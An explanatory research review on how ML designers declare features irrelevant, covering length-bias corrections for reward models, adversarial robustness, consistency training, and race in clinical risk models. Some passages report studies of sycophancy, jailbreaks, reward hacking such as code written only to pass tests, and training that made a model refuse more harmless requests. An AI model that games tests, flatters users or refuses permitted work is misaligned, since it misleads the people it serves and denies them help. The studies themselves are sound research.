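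The results partly fit this arithmetic. In one experiment, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" in 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. After further training against an ordinary reward model, a chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty cut that to 63% and the conditional penalty to 20%. With film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the measured bias most, but accuracy was about 59%, compared with 74% with no correction and 88% with the unconditional penalty. The paper leaves the reason for future work.

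The conditional version also relies on the judges. If they chose some long answers only for their length, the long chosen answers include padded ones, and the penalty pushes the reward model to score that group as highly as the short answers that won on merit. Neither version guarantees the invariance defined at the start of this report. Independence is only a necessary condition for it, so the test can rule out some bad reward models, but passing it doesn't show that a model is good.

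### Correct answers that lose for being long

Grade-school maths is a good test because an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, Fein and colleagues had a language model write a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be two to three times longer with the same result, averaging 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

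| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Verbose answer wins after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, has the usual bias toward long answers. It does no better than chance when the solutions are of similar length, and its 83.7% on verbose answers comes from this bias. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B chooses a concise correct solution over a wrong one four times in five, but does little better than chance when the correct solution is long.

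Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which their developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, since the models differ in many other ways. The researchers describe checking the concise solutions for correctness but don't mention a second check after the rewriting. If the rewriting introduced errors, part of the penalty would be deserved.

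Projection narrowed the gap in every model, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise answers stayed within a point of its original value for the four newer models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The usual check for length bias would have been misleading for these models. On RewardBench 2, scores rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A designer who saw only those figures would add a length penalty, which would make the maths problem worse. Projection instead raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation to 0.44. A correlation across many prompts mixes the effect of padding with the fact that some prompts get answers that are both longer and better.

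### Easy and Hard pairs on RM-Bench

RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts, separates style from correctness. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings, lists and bold type. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the same style as the wrong answer in Normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in Hard pairs.

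A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. Normal accuracy therefore measures how well a model does without help from style, and any Easy accuracy above that level comes from a style preference that happens to favor the better answer. A successful correction should lower Easy accuracy somewhat. Overcorrection begins when Easy accuracy falls below Normal and Hard accuracy rises above it, because the model then prefers plain answers.

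| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX, calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, length-only reweighting | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 |

The first three rows come from Shinoda and colleagues and the last three from single training runs by Wang and colleagues. By this standard, the length penalty was too weak for FsfairX, although it lowered performance on Easy pairs by six points. Calibration clearly overshot, possibly because it fits a single curve to answers from all prompts. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, the curve is steeper than the bias within any one prompt, and subtracting it removes too much.

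When Li and colleagues raised λ, the strength of DIR's correction, from 1 to 10, Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9%, and they describe the stronger setting as too restrictive for easy examples. But Hard accuracy at that setting was still lower, at 64.4%, so the model still favoured the richer style, and its overall score rose slightly. The fall in Normal accuracy from 73.6% to 71.3% is a clearer sign of damage, because those pairs have no style difference to explain it.

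Easy and Hard accuracy don't have to trade off. A Skywork model trained on 26 million curated pairs scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. The same model, Skywork-Llama-8B, lost 7.5 points because of verbosity in the maths experiment. A model can do very well on RM-Bench and still penalize length in a narrower setting.

### Reweighting the training pairs

The two reweighting rows in the table need some explanation. *Patterning* keeps the preference data but changes how much each pair counts. Wang and colleagues first train a reward model, then estimate how giving each training pair a little more weight would change the model's loss on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. They collect these estimates in a matrix χ and choose a desired change dμ. The weight of pair j is

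ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest reweighting that should produce the change. Their main target asks for higher loss on Easy pairs and lower loss on Hard ones, so the fall in Easy accuracy is deliberate. If a weight comes out negative, they swap the pair's labels and train on it with the sign removed.

Patterning tends to give lower weights to pairs whose chosen answer is longer, with a correlation of −0.23. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether weighting by length alone would work as well. Their length-only version lowers a pair's weight in proportion to how much longer the chosen answer is, scaled to match patterning, and leaves pairs with unusual length differences at a weight of 1. It overcorrected badly, as the table shows, and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 74.0% to 64.6%, while patterning reduced it to 72.5%.

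The scaling accounts for much of this. It lowers the weight by about 2.5 for each standard deviation of extra length, so the weight turns negative once the chosen answer is about 0.4 standard deviations longer than is typical. From there up to one standard deviation, the rule for negative weights trains the model to prefer the answer the judges rejected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned version might do better. The result rules out a crude length rule at that strength, but it doesn't show that every length rule would fail.

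Patterning had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its correction was too strong for one kind of prompt and too weak for another. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the right answer is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on the Easy version of these pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, while Hard accuracy rose to 89.1%. In maths, the same weights left the old bias largely in place, with accuracy of 77.3% on Easy pairs and 35.2% on Hard pairs.

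Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. In these pairs, length was a sign that the assistant had answered the question. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers set these weights back to 1, Easy accuracy on the harmless questions recovered to 83.0%, with no loss on Hard pairs overall.

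### Narrower corrections

One way to address overcorrection is to set separate goals for different kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues' second target specifies the desired change separately for chat, code, maths, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. With this target, Easy accuracy on the harmless requests that sound harmful fell by only 1.7 points, and overall Hard accuracy still rose by 10.2, but the drop on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. The target also treats style as irrelevant within each group, and somebody has to choose the groups.

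Another response is to intervene on fewer parts of the network. Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activity tracks one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. They fix those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. The score then becomes r(x, m\*) instead of r(x, m(x)), where m stands for the selected neurons. For the question about autumn leaves, this was enough to put the true answer ahead.

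On RM-Bench, the method avoided large losses on Easy pairs, but this is less impressive because it also changed scores little on Hard pairs. FsfairX went from 88.4% to 89.0% on Easy and from 49.8% to 49.0% on Hard, so its bias remained. A smaller reward model gained two points on Hard and lost half a point on Easy. The method also assumes that all five features are irrelevant for every prompt, even those that ask for key terms in bold.

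SteerRM, a 2026 method that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, suppresses internal features associated with headings, lists and other markup. Its best result in the main configuration was a gain of 10.3 points on Hard pairs, with a loss of 5.5 on Easy ones. Its declaration is narrower because it covers formatting but not length. Even so, formatting is relevant when a user asks for a table.

Bu and colleagues (2025) proposed adaptive length bias mitigation, and Fein and colleagues cite them for the observation that existing corrections often overcorrect and hurt performance. According to Li and colleagues, the method penalizes the linear correlation between reward and length while the reward model trains. In their RM-Bench comparison, it kept Easy accuracy at 90.3%, but its overall score of 67.4% was below DIR's. Such a penalty still applies to the whole linear correlation, including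 the part that comes from better answers being longer.

Explicit requests about length are harder to handle for all the corrections that subtract a term based only on length. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer by 1.0 when the user asks for detail, and a short answer by 0.4 when the user asks for one sentence. Both rankings are right. If calibration subtracts 1.2 from the long answer because long answers score higher on average, the short answer wrongly wins by 0.2 in the first case and wins by 1.6 in the second. A correction b(|x|, q) that also depended on the prompt q could preserve both rankings. Fitting it would require enough scored answers of different lengths for each kind of request, and a decision about how to treat the many prompts that don't mention length.

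## Training models to respond alike to altered inputs

The corrections for length act on a reward model. A designer can also declare features irrelevant by listing changes to the input that should not affect the response and training the system itself to ignore them. This goes wrong if the list includes a change that does call for a different response.

Researchers first met the problem in image classifiers. An attacker can change a photograph's pixels so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier now labels a dog as a cat. The usual defence trains the classifier to give one label to every version of a picture within a set distance ε of the original. For a picture x with label y, training aims for

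f(x + Δ) = y whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the classifier, Δ is the alteration and ‖Δ‖ is its size, such as the largest change to any pixel. The formula compares the answer for the altered picture with the label of the original. It therefore assumes that no alteration within the limit changes what the picture shows.

### Small changes that turn one digit into another

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In one case they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A classifier that still answers "3" is behaving as it was trained to, but its answer is wrong. They call such a picture an *invariance-based adversarial example*, in which a small alteration changes the label people would give but not the classifier's answer. In a *sensitivity-based*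 example, the classifier's answer changes even though the picture still shows the same digit.

Preventing one of these errors can cause the other. Suppose that shifting the 3 slightly to one side changes 60 pixels and leaves it a 3. A limit of 10 pixels does not protect against the shift, but a limit of 60 requires the classifier to call the 5 a 3. No limit avoids both errors, because the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. A better measure would place every picture of a 3 closer to a given 3 than any picture of a 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as classifying every picture correctly, since a program could use it to label any picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

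To see how often this matters, the researchers wrote a program that moves a test picture towards the most similar picture of another digit without exceeding the limit. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so with a limit of 0.4 a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and the black background can brighten to 0.4. Forty people then labelled the altered pictures. At that limit, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's 100 pictures and 88% of those that one researcher altered by hand.

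An ordinary classifier agreed with the human labels on 51% of the program's successful pictures, while Binary-ABS, a classifier designed to resist pixel changes, agreed on 8%. All the robust classifiers did worse than the ordinary one, and training against larger changes made the problem worse.

One classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test pictures, it would keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 pictures, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade pictures. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even when the change to the picture has made that label wrong.

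Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary tests if the data contain a feature that is both predictive and hard to disturb. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the effect with an artificial task in which a feature x₁, equal to +½ or −½, fully determines the right label. A second feature x₂, equal to +1 or −1, is nearly unrelated to the label in general but strongly correlated with it in a tidied dataset. An alteration of 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. Training for robustness to alterations of that size therefore leads the model to rely on x₂, the wrong feature, because x₂ is larger.

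Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits, which really are harmless changes, made the robust classifiers agree more with the human labels. The classifiers trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended classifier.

Later work has tried to define harmless alterations better. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure how far an alteration moves a picture towards another class, as a fraction of the distance to that class. If the nearest other class begins 10 units away, moving 8 units straight towards it scores 0.8, while moving 50 units at right angles to the directions of all other classes scores 0. Heavy blur can then count as safe and a much smaller but meaningful change as unsafe. In practice, the method estimates the unsafe directions from labelled training pictures, so it can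 miss directions that those pictures don't represent.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, show that classifiers also treat too many inputs alike when those inputs are unlike any real picture. They began with random static and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. Each image consisted of 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network the resulting "cats" varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions. This seems to contradict the MNIST results, but Tramèr and colleagues counted only altered pictures that people could still label. Robustness training may well reduce the amount of static that a network classifies as a cat and still make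 the network miss the change when a 3 is altered into a 5.

### Matching a model's responses with and without a cue

For language models, the same approach is called *consistency training*. One target is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, pair a clean prompt that asks a multiple-choice question with a wrapped prompt that adds a *cue*, such as the user's remark that they like answer A. The designer declares that the cue should make no difference.

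Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the output. The model answers the clean prompt, and then trains to produce the same words in response to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state instead. Its loss is

average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the list of numbers that the model computes at that layer and position, and h₀ is the same list from the model before training. The average covers only the words that end both prompts, because matching every position made training unstable.

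Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, resisted wrong suggestions on 68% of questions before training and on 80% after training with either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86% to 87% with ACT and to 89% with BCT. Accuracy on questions without cues never fell by more than about 2.5 points. But the suggested answer was wrong in every training pair and every sycophancy test, so these figures don't measure how training affected the models' responses to correct suggestions.

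Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much. They judge the effect on instruction-following to be small, but one result from using BCT against jailbreaks is less reassuring. Jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in text that gets the model to comply. The training cut their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, but on another it also cut the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered from 98% to 73%. Every target response in that training was a refusal, so the model may simply have learned to refuse more. Some milder settings caused a smaller drop in harmless requests answered.

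### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran the missing test. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. They used BCT, ACT and two other methods, AttCT and RMCT. AttCT matches the model's attention patterns, meaning how strongly each part of the question influences the processing of the rest. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested letter equally often with and without the suggestion.

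All four methods reduced the harm from wrong suggestions. Among questions that the model answered correctly on its own, the share on which it adopted a wrong suggestion fell from 49% to between 9% and 26% on Gemma, depending on the method, and from 55.5% to between 4% and 35% on Llama. The methods protected less well against other kinds of cue. On Llama, BCT even raised the rate at which the model accepted an argument for a wrong option from 51% to 74%.

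When a cue suggests the correct answer, the fairest comparison uses questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. Gupta and colleagues suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one, and counted how often the model gave the suggested letter.

| Model and method | Follows a correct cue, before → after | Follows a wrong cue, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
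| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

The "before" figures vary because each method has its own set of questions that the model gets wrong both times. In every row, the two kinds of cue lost about the same amount of influence.

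The "before" columns also show that neither model was good at telling the two kinds of suggestion apart before training. This is unsurprising, because a bare suggestion contains no argument to check. The model can recognize a correct one only from what it already knows, and these are questions it gets wrong. Training therefore did little harm to the models' ability to tell suggestions apart, but it removed a large benefit, since before training they accepted a correct suggestion about six times out of ten.

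Gupta and colleagues report that Tang and Khanna (2026) used a target equivalent to BCT's to train two other models, both reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, and that these also agreed less often with users who suggested the right answer.

### Cues in other positions

All the training cues came before the question. Gupta and colleagues moved the test cues to three other places and measured how much each method reduced the model's tendency to follow wrong cues.

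| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
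| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

A negative number means that the trained model followed wrong cues more often than the original model did. After training with ACT or AttCT, a user who gives the right answer first will usually fail to persuade the model, but one who gives a wrong answer last will succeed almost as often as before. Late cues were stronger before training, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared early and late cues of similar strength.

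RMCT on Llama is a real exception. On Gemma, RMCT's figures for late cues are misleading because the model had come to answer "D" on about half of all questions, and a model that answers "D" regardless of the cue will appear unaffected by cues suggesting A, B or C. A stricter count that allows for this reduces RMCT's last two figures on Gemma to 18% and 10%.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of attention heads, components that transfer information between positions in the text. They had previously found that these heads carry cues to the answer. For errors that cues still caused after training, they reset the heads to the state they would have had without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The mechanism that passes cues on therefore still works after training, and training seems mainly to weaken its effect.

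### Why the objective produces this

None of the four objectives includes the right answer. Suppose a model answers 54 when asked for 7 × 8, and a user correctly suggests 56. BCT's target is the model's own answer without the suggestion, so it trains the model to reply "54". The training data contained 239 correct suggestions, and the BCT target contradicted 144 of them for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

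RMCT works differently but has the same blind spot. If p is how often the model gives the suggested letter with the cue and p₀ is how often it does so without it, the reward for one answer is

−(p − p₀)(y − p)

where y is 1 if the answer is the suggested letter and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.2, giving the suggested letter earns −0.15 and giving any other letter earns +0.35, whether or not the suggestion is correct. The pressure stops only when p equals p₀. Ignoring the cue likewise gives the best possible result on the other three objectives.

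The obvious remedy is to use targets that depend on whether the cue is right, and Gupta and colleagues tried two for BCT. The *gold-gated* version uses the answer key to keep the model's own answer if it is correct, replace a wrong answer if the cue is correct, and drop the question if both are wrong. *Bayes-BCT* shifts the target towards the suggested option as if suggestions were right with probability r. Suppose the model gives its top option 70% and the three others 10% each, and the user suggests one of those three. With r = 0.8, the suggested option rises from 10% to 57%.

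Neither version became selective. The table shows how much less often Gemma followed each kind of cue, averaged over all four positions.

| Training targets | Fall for correct cues | Fall for wrong cues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BCT | 38.4 points | 30.4 points |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 27.6 points | 19.1 points |
| Gold-gated BCT | 24.3 points | 22.9 points |

A method counted as selective only if it reduced the influence of correct cues by at most half as much as it reduced the influence of wrong ones. Both versions mostly weakened the influence of correct and wrong cues alike. On Llama, the gold-gated version barely reduced how much the model followed wrong cues, and Bayes-BCT slightly increased it.

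The Bayes-BCT result is weaker evidence for or against the general idea than it might seem, because only about 20% of the training suggestions were correct. This is slightly worse than random, since a random suggestion among four options is right 25% of the time. Setting r to 0.2 would have lowered the suggested option's probability from 10% to about 8%. Ignoring the cue was close to the best policy on this dataset, and setting r to 0.8 taught the models to trust unreliable suggestions.

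Putting the training cues in all four positions extended the protection. It reduced Gemma's tendency to follow wrong cues at the end of the prompt by 93%, up from 18%. But the influence of correct cues also fell by 67 points, the largest drop of any version.

Some of BCT's effect is unrelated to cues. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on its own answers to prompts without cues, it followed wrong cues less, by about half as much as with BCT. The same control made Llama follow cues more. Both models are small and gave single-letter answers, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for answers with written reasoning, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over. The loss of correct cues is more likely to carry over, since it follows from the objectives and appeared in every training run.

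### When the behaviour to be copied is already bad

Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs per cell.

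| Misbehaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as writing code that only passes the tests | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a spurious feature of restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle behaviour and strengthens coherent behaviour. Reward hacking took many forms, from guessing the test cases to repeating a question to raise a count. Answers to related prompts therefore disagreed, and training for agreement disrupted the habit. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. As a check, Africa and Mani compared the answers that two models of different sizes gave to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits their explanation, but they compared only two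 kinds of misbehaviour, and did so after they had the main results.

Their other experiments suggest that the methods work through more than one process. Five of the seven methods have the model generate new training answers, in several cases by choosing among candidates. Training on the model's own answers without choosing or revising them also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points. Sycophancy changed by −0.7 points under this training, but increased by 7.8 points under a method in which the model revises its own drafts. Training on self-generated text may therefore explain much of the improvement in reward hacking, while choosing and revising seem to affect sycophancy.

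The contrast with Irpan and colleagues has a simpler explanation. Africa and Mani point out that ordinary models usually answer clean prompts well, so copying those answers spreads good behaviour, while their own models were already sycophantic and often misbehaved on clean prompts too. How they misbehaved is unclear, since the clean prompt in the printed example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and includes no opinion to agree with. Perhaps the models' tendency to confirm had spread to prompts that suggested no answer. Starting with better behaviour seems to help. Averaged over methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 and hardly changed in the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

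One of their pairs also shows how easily a designer can list an alteration that the model shouldn't ignore. In the clean prompt, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The wrapped prompt adds that the user will take significant risks for higher returns, and the training target is the model's answer to the clean prompt. The added sentence may well lead a badly trained model to give reckless advice. But a good financial adviser would want to know it, if only to explain why the user shouldn't risk an emergency fund. A test that counts only harmful answers would not reveal that the model had learned to ignore what its users want.

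### How often cues must be right

A designer could accept all this and still prefer a model that ignores suggestions, on the grounds that most of them are wrong. Whether that holds depends on three other numbers: how often the model is right on its own (a), how often a wrong cue overturns a right answer (H), and how often a correct cue repairs a wrong one (G). If a share c of cues is correct, and cues are equally reliable on questions the model knows and questions it doesn't, following them gains c(1 − a)G and loses (1 − c)aH. The two balance at

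c = aH / (aH + (1 − a)G)

Suppose the model can answer 50 of 100 questions, H is 50% and G is 60%, which is close to the untrained models' behaviour with early cues. If 20% of cues are correct, they repair 6 answers and spoil 20, so ignoring them is clearly better. If 60% are correct, they repair 18 and spoil 10. The cues repair as many answers as they spoil when 45% of them are correct. With the average falls that Gupta and colleagues measured, the same formula gives a break-even share of about 40% for BCT on Gemma and 48% for ACT on Llama.

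The defence is stronger for better models, which have more right answers to lose. With the same H and G, a model that is right 90% of the time breaks even only when 88% of cues are correct. The defence is also stronger if spoiling a right answer is worse than leaving a wrong one uncorrected. If it is three times as bad, the first model's break-even share of correct cues rises from 45% to 71%.

The defence is weaker if users tend to be right where the model is wrong. A doctor correcting a chatbot about a patient may be such a user, and an average over all suggestions would hide how useful those corrections are. But if users are right only about things the model already knows, their suggestions can't fix its mistakes, however often they are correct.

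The model could also follow cues only when it would otherwise guess, rather than ignore every cue or follow cues as readily as before. Suppose it is confident on 60 of the 100 questions and gets 40 of them right, and guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right. It could then follow cues only on the 40 questions where it would otherwise guess.

| Share of cues that are correct | Right answers if it ignores all cues | If it follows cues as before | If it follows cues only when guessing |
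|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 36 | 48 |
| 60% | 50 | 58 | 64 |

A model that follows cues only when it would otherwise guess improves its accuracy if more than 25% of the cues are correct, because its guesses are right 25% of the time. To learn this policy, a model needs training that sometimes rewards it for following a cue. Gupta and colleagues cite Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with cues that were correct half the time and rewarded only correct answers. Their models maintained their performance when the cue was right.

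## Systems told to ignore people's group membership

Designers usually tell a system to ignore padding or a user's hint because they expect better answers. With race, sex and religion, the reason is more often moral or legal. A lender shouldn't charge a woman more than a man with the same finances, even if past data would support it. The declaration can still go wrong in two ways. A system may go on using group membership after its designer has deleted it, and group membership sometimes matters to what the designer wants.

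### What happens when a designer deletes the feature

Deleting race from the input leaves other features that correlate with it, as with the university that never learned applicants' race but still responded to it through their high school. Fierce Healthcare's *Excluding race and ethnicity data makes algorithm bias worse* describes a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, that estimates a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and address. A model given both can learn to make much the same estimate without anyone intending it.

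Suppose a lender used to approve 70% of applicants from group A and 60% of equally qualified applicants from group B. Four fifths of the applicants in the north of the city belong to B, and four fifths of those in the south belong to A. A model that receives the district but not the group learns approval rates of 62% for the north and 68% for the south. If the two districts have equally many applicants, the model approves 66.8% of group A and 63.2% of group B, so 3.6 points of the original ten-point gap remain. The model also penalizes members of group A who live in the north.

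Deleting group membership also makes a model average over groups for whom the same evidence means different things. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups have no recorded family history of some cancer, and their true risk is 5% in group A and 8% in group B. A model that doesn't know the group predicts 6.5% for everyone, which is the correct average for all 2,000 people but too high for group A and too low for group B. If doctors screen only people whose predicted risk is above 7%, they screen nobody, even though group B's true risk is above that threshold.

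| Rule | People screened | Future cancer patients among them |
|---|---|---|
| Blind model, 7% threshold | 0 | 0 of 130 |
| Model that knows the group, 7% threshold | 1,000 | 80 of 130 |
| Blind model, 6% threshold | 2,000 | 130 of 130 |

Group membership can help predict risk without causing it. Suppose the risk is 14% for people with a family history and 4% for people without one. If 10% of the people in group A with no recorded history actually have one, their average risk is 5%. If 40% of the people in group B with no recorded history have one, their average risk is 8%. Group membership helps here only because group B's records are worse. If clinics took equally good histories from everyone, the designer could drop it without losing accuracy.

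### Cancer models without race

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a similar pattern among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a relative with colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they were slightly more likely to develop the disease within ten years. A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80 for white participants but only 1.02 for Black participants. A model without race applied a multiplier of 1.26 to everyone and underestimated the risk for Black participants overall. Adding race to the model raised Black participants' share of the half of the sample with the higher predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

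Zink and colleagues consider poorer recording an important cause, and their results held when they adjusted for education, income and insurance. But missing histories alone can't explain a drop from 1.80 to 1.02. If a family history multiplies risk by 1.8, and a fraction h of the people without a recorded history have one, a recorded history will appear to multiply risk by 1.8/(1 + 0.8h). To reach 1.02, h would have to be about 96%. Even for 1.34, the top of the study's confidence interval, h would have to be about 43%. Some of the reported histories may have been wrong, or family history may predict less for other reasons. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* also ended up with family history in its model for European Americans but not in its model for African Americans. So better interviews might not be enough to make race redundant.

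Removing race had a larger effect in a breast cancer model that helps doctors decide how often to screen. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, tested the model with and without race on data from 931,186 women. In the table, "flagged" means the model put a woman at intermediate or high risk of advanced cancer over six years of annual screening.

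| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black women: predicted risk ÷ observed risk | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Black women flagged | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| Black women with advanced cancer flagged | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Asian women: predicted risk ÷ observed risk | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Asian women flagged | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Asian women with advanced cancer flagged | 6.1% | 16.7% |

A model with a term for each group matches each group's average in the data used to fit it, so the ratios of 1.00 are unsurprising. The 0.61 is more informative. Correlated features did little to make up for leaving out race. The model's predicted yearly risk was 0.043 percentage points higher for Black women than for white women when it included race, and 0.007 points higher when it didn't, about a sixth as much.

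Removing race barely changed how well the model ranked Black women against each other, but it lowered their predicted risks, so fewer of them crossed a threshold that applied to everyone, as in the invented example. At the observed rates, about 50 of every 10,000 Black women would develop advanced cancer over six years. The model with race would flag about 14 more of those 50 than the model without it, but it would flag about 3,400 more women in total. Extra screening leads to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies.

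The evidence on including race is mixed. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared models for 4,230 patients who had had surgery. Without race, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Including race mostly corrected this and reduced the share of recurrences missed among Hispanic patients from 12.0% to 9.2%. But the model without race ranked Black patients slightly better, and its estimated net benefit for them was slightly higher (72.5% against 70.9% of the maximum). Fitting a separate model to each group made the rankings worse for every group, probably because the groups were small. The data included only 554 Black patients, so none of these differences is very certain.

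### The race term in kidney estimates

In kidney medicine, removing race from the equations used to estimate kidney function gave Black patients more access to care. Doctors usually estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. The standard US equations also used age, sex and race. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the race term raised Black patients' estimates by 15.9% or 21.2%, depending on the equation.

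A higher estimate of kidney function means healthier kidneys, and so less urgency. SRTR (2024), the US registry of transplant recipients, explains that candidates could have waiting time backdated if the race term had kept their estimate above 20 millilitres per minute and a race-neutral equation would have put it at 20 or below. If a non-Black patient's estimate was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would have had an estimate of 20.9, and could not have started accruing waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

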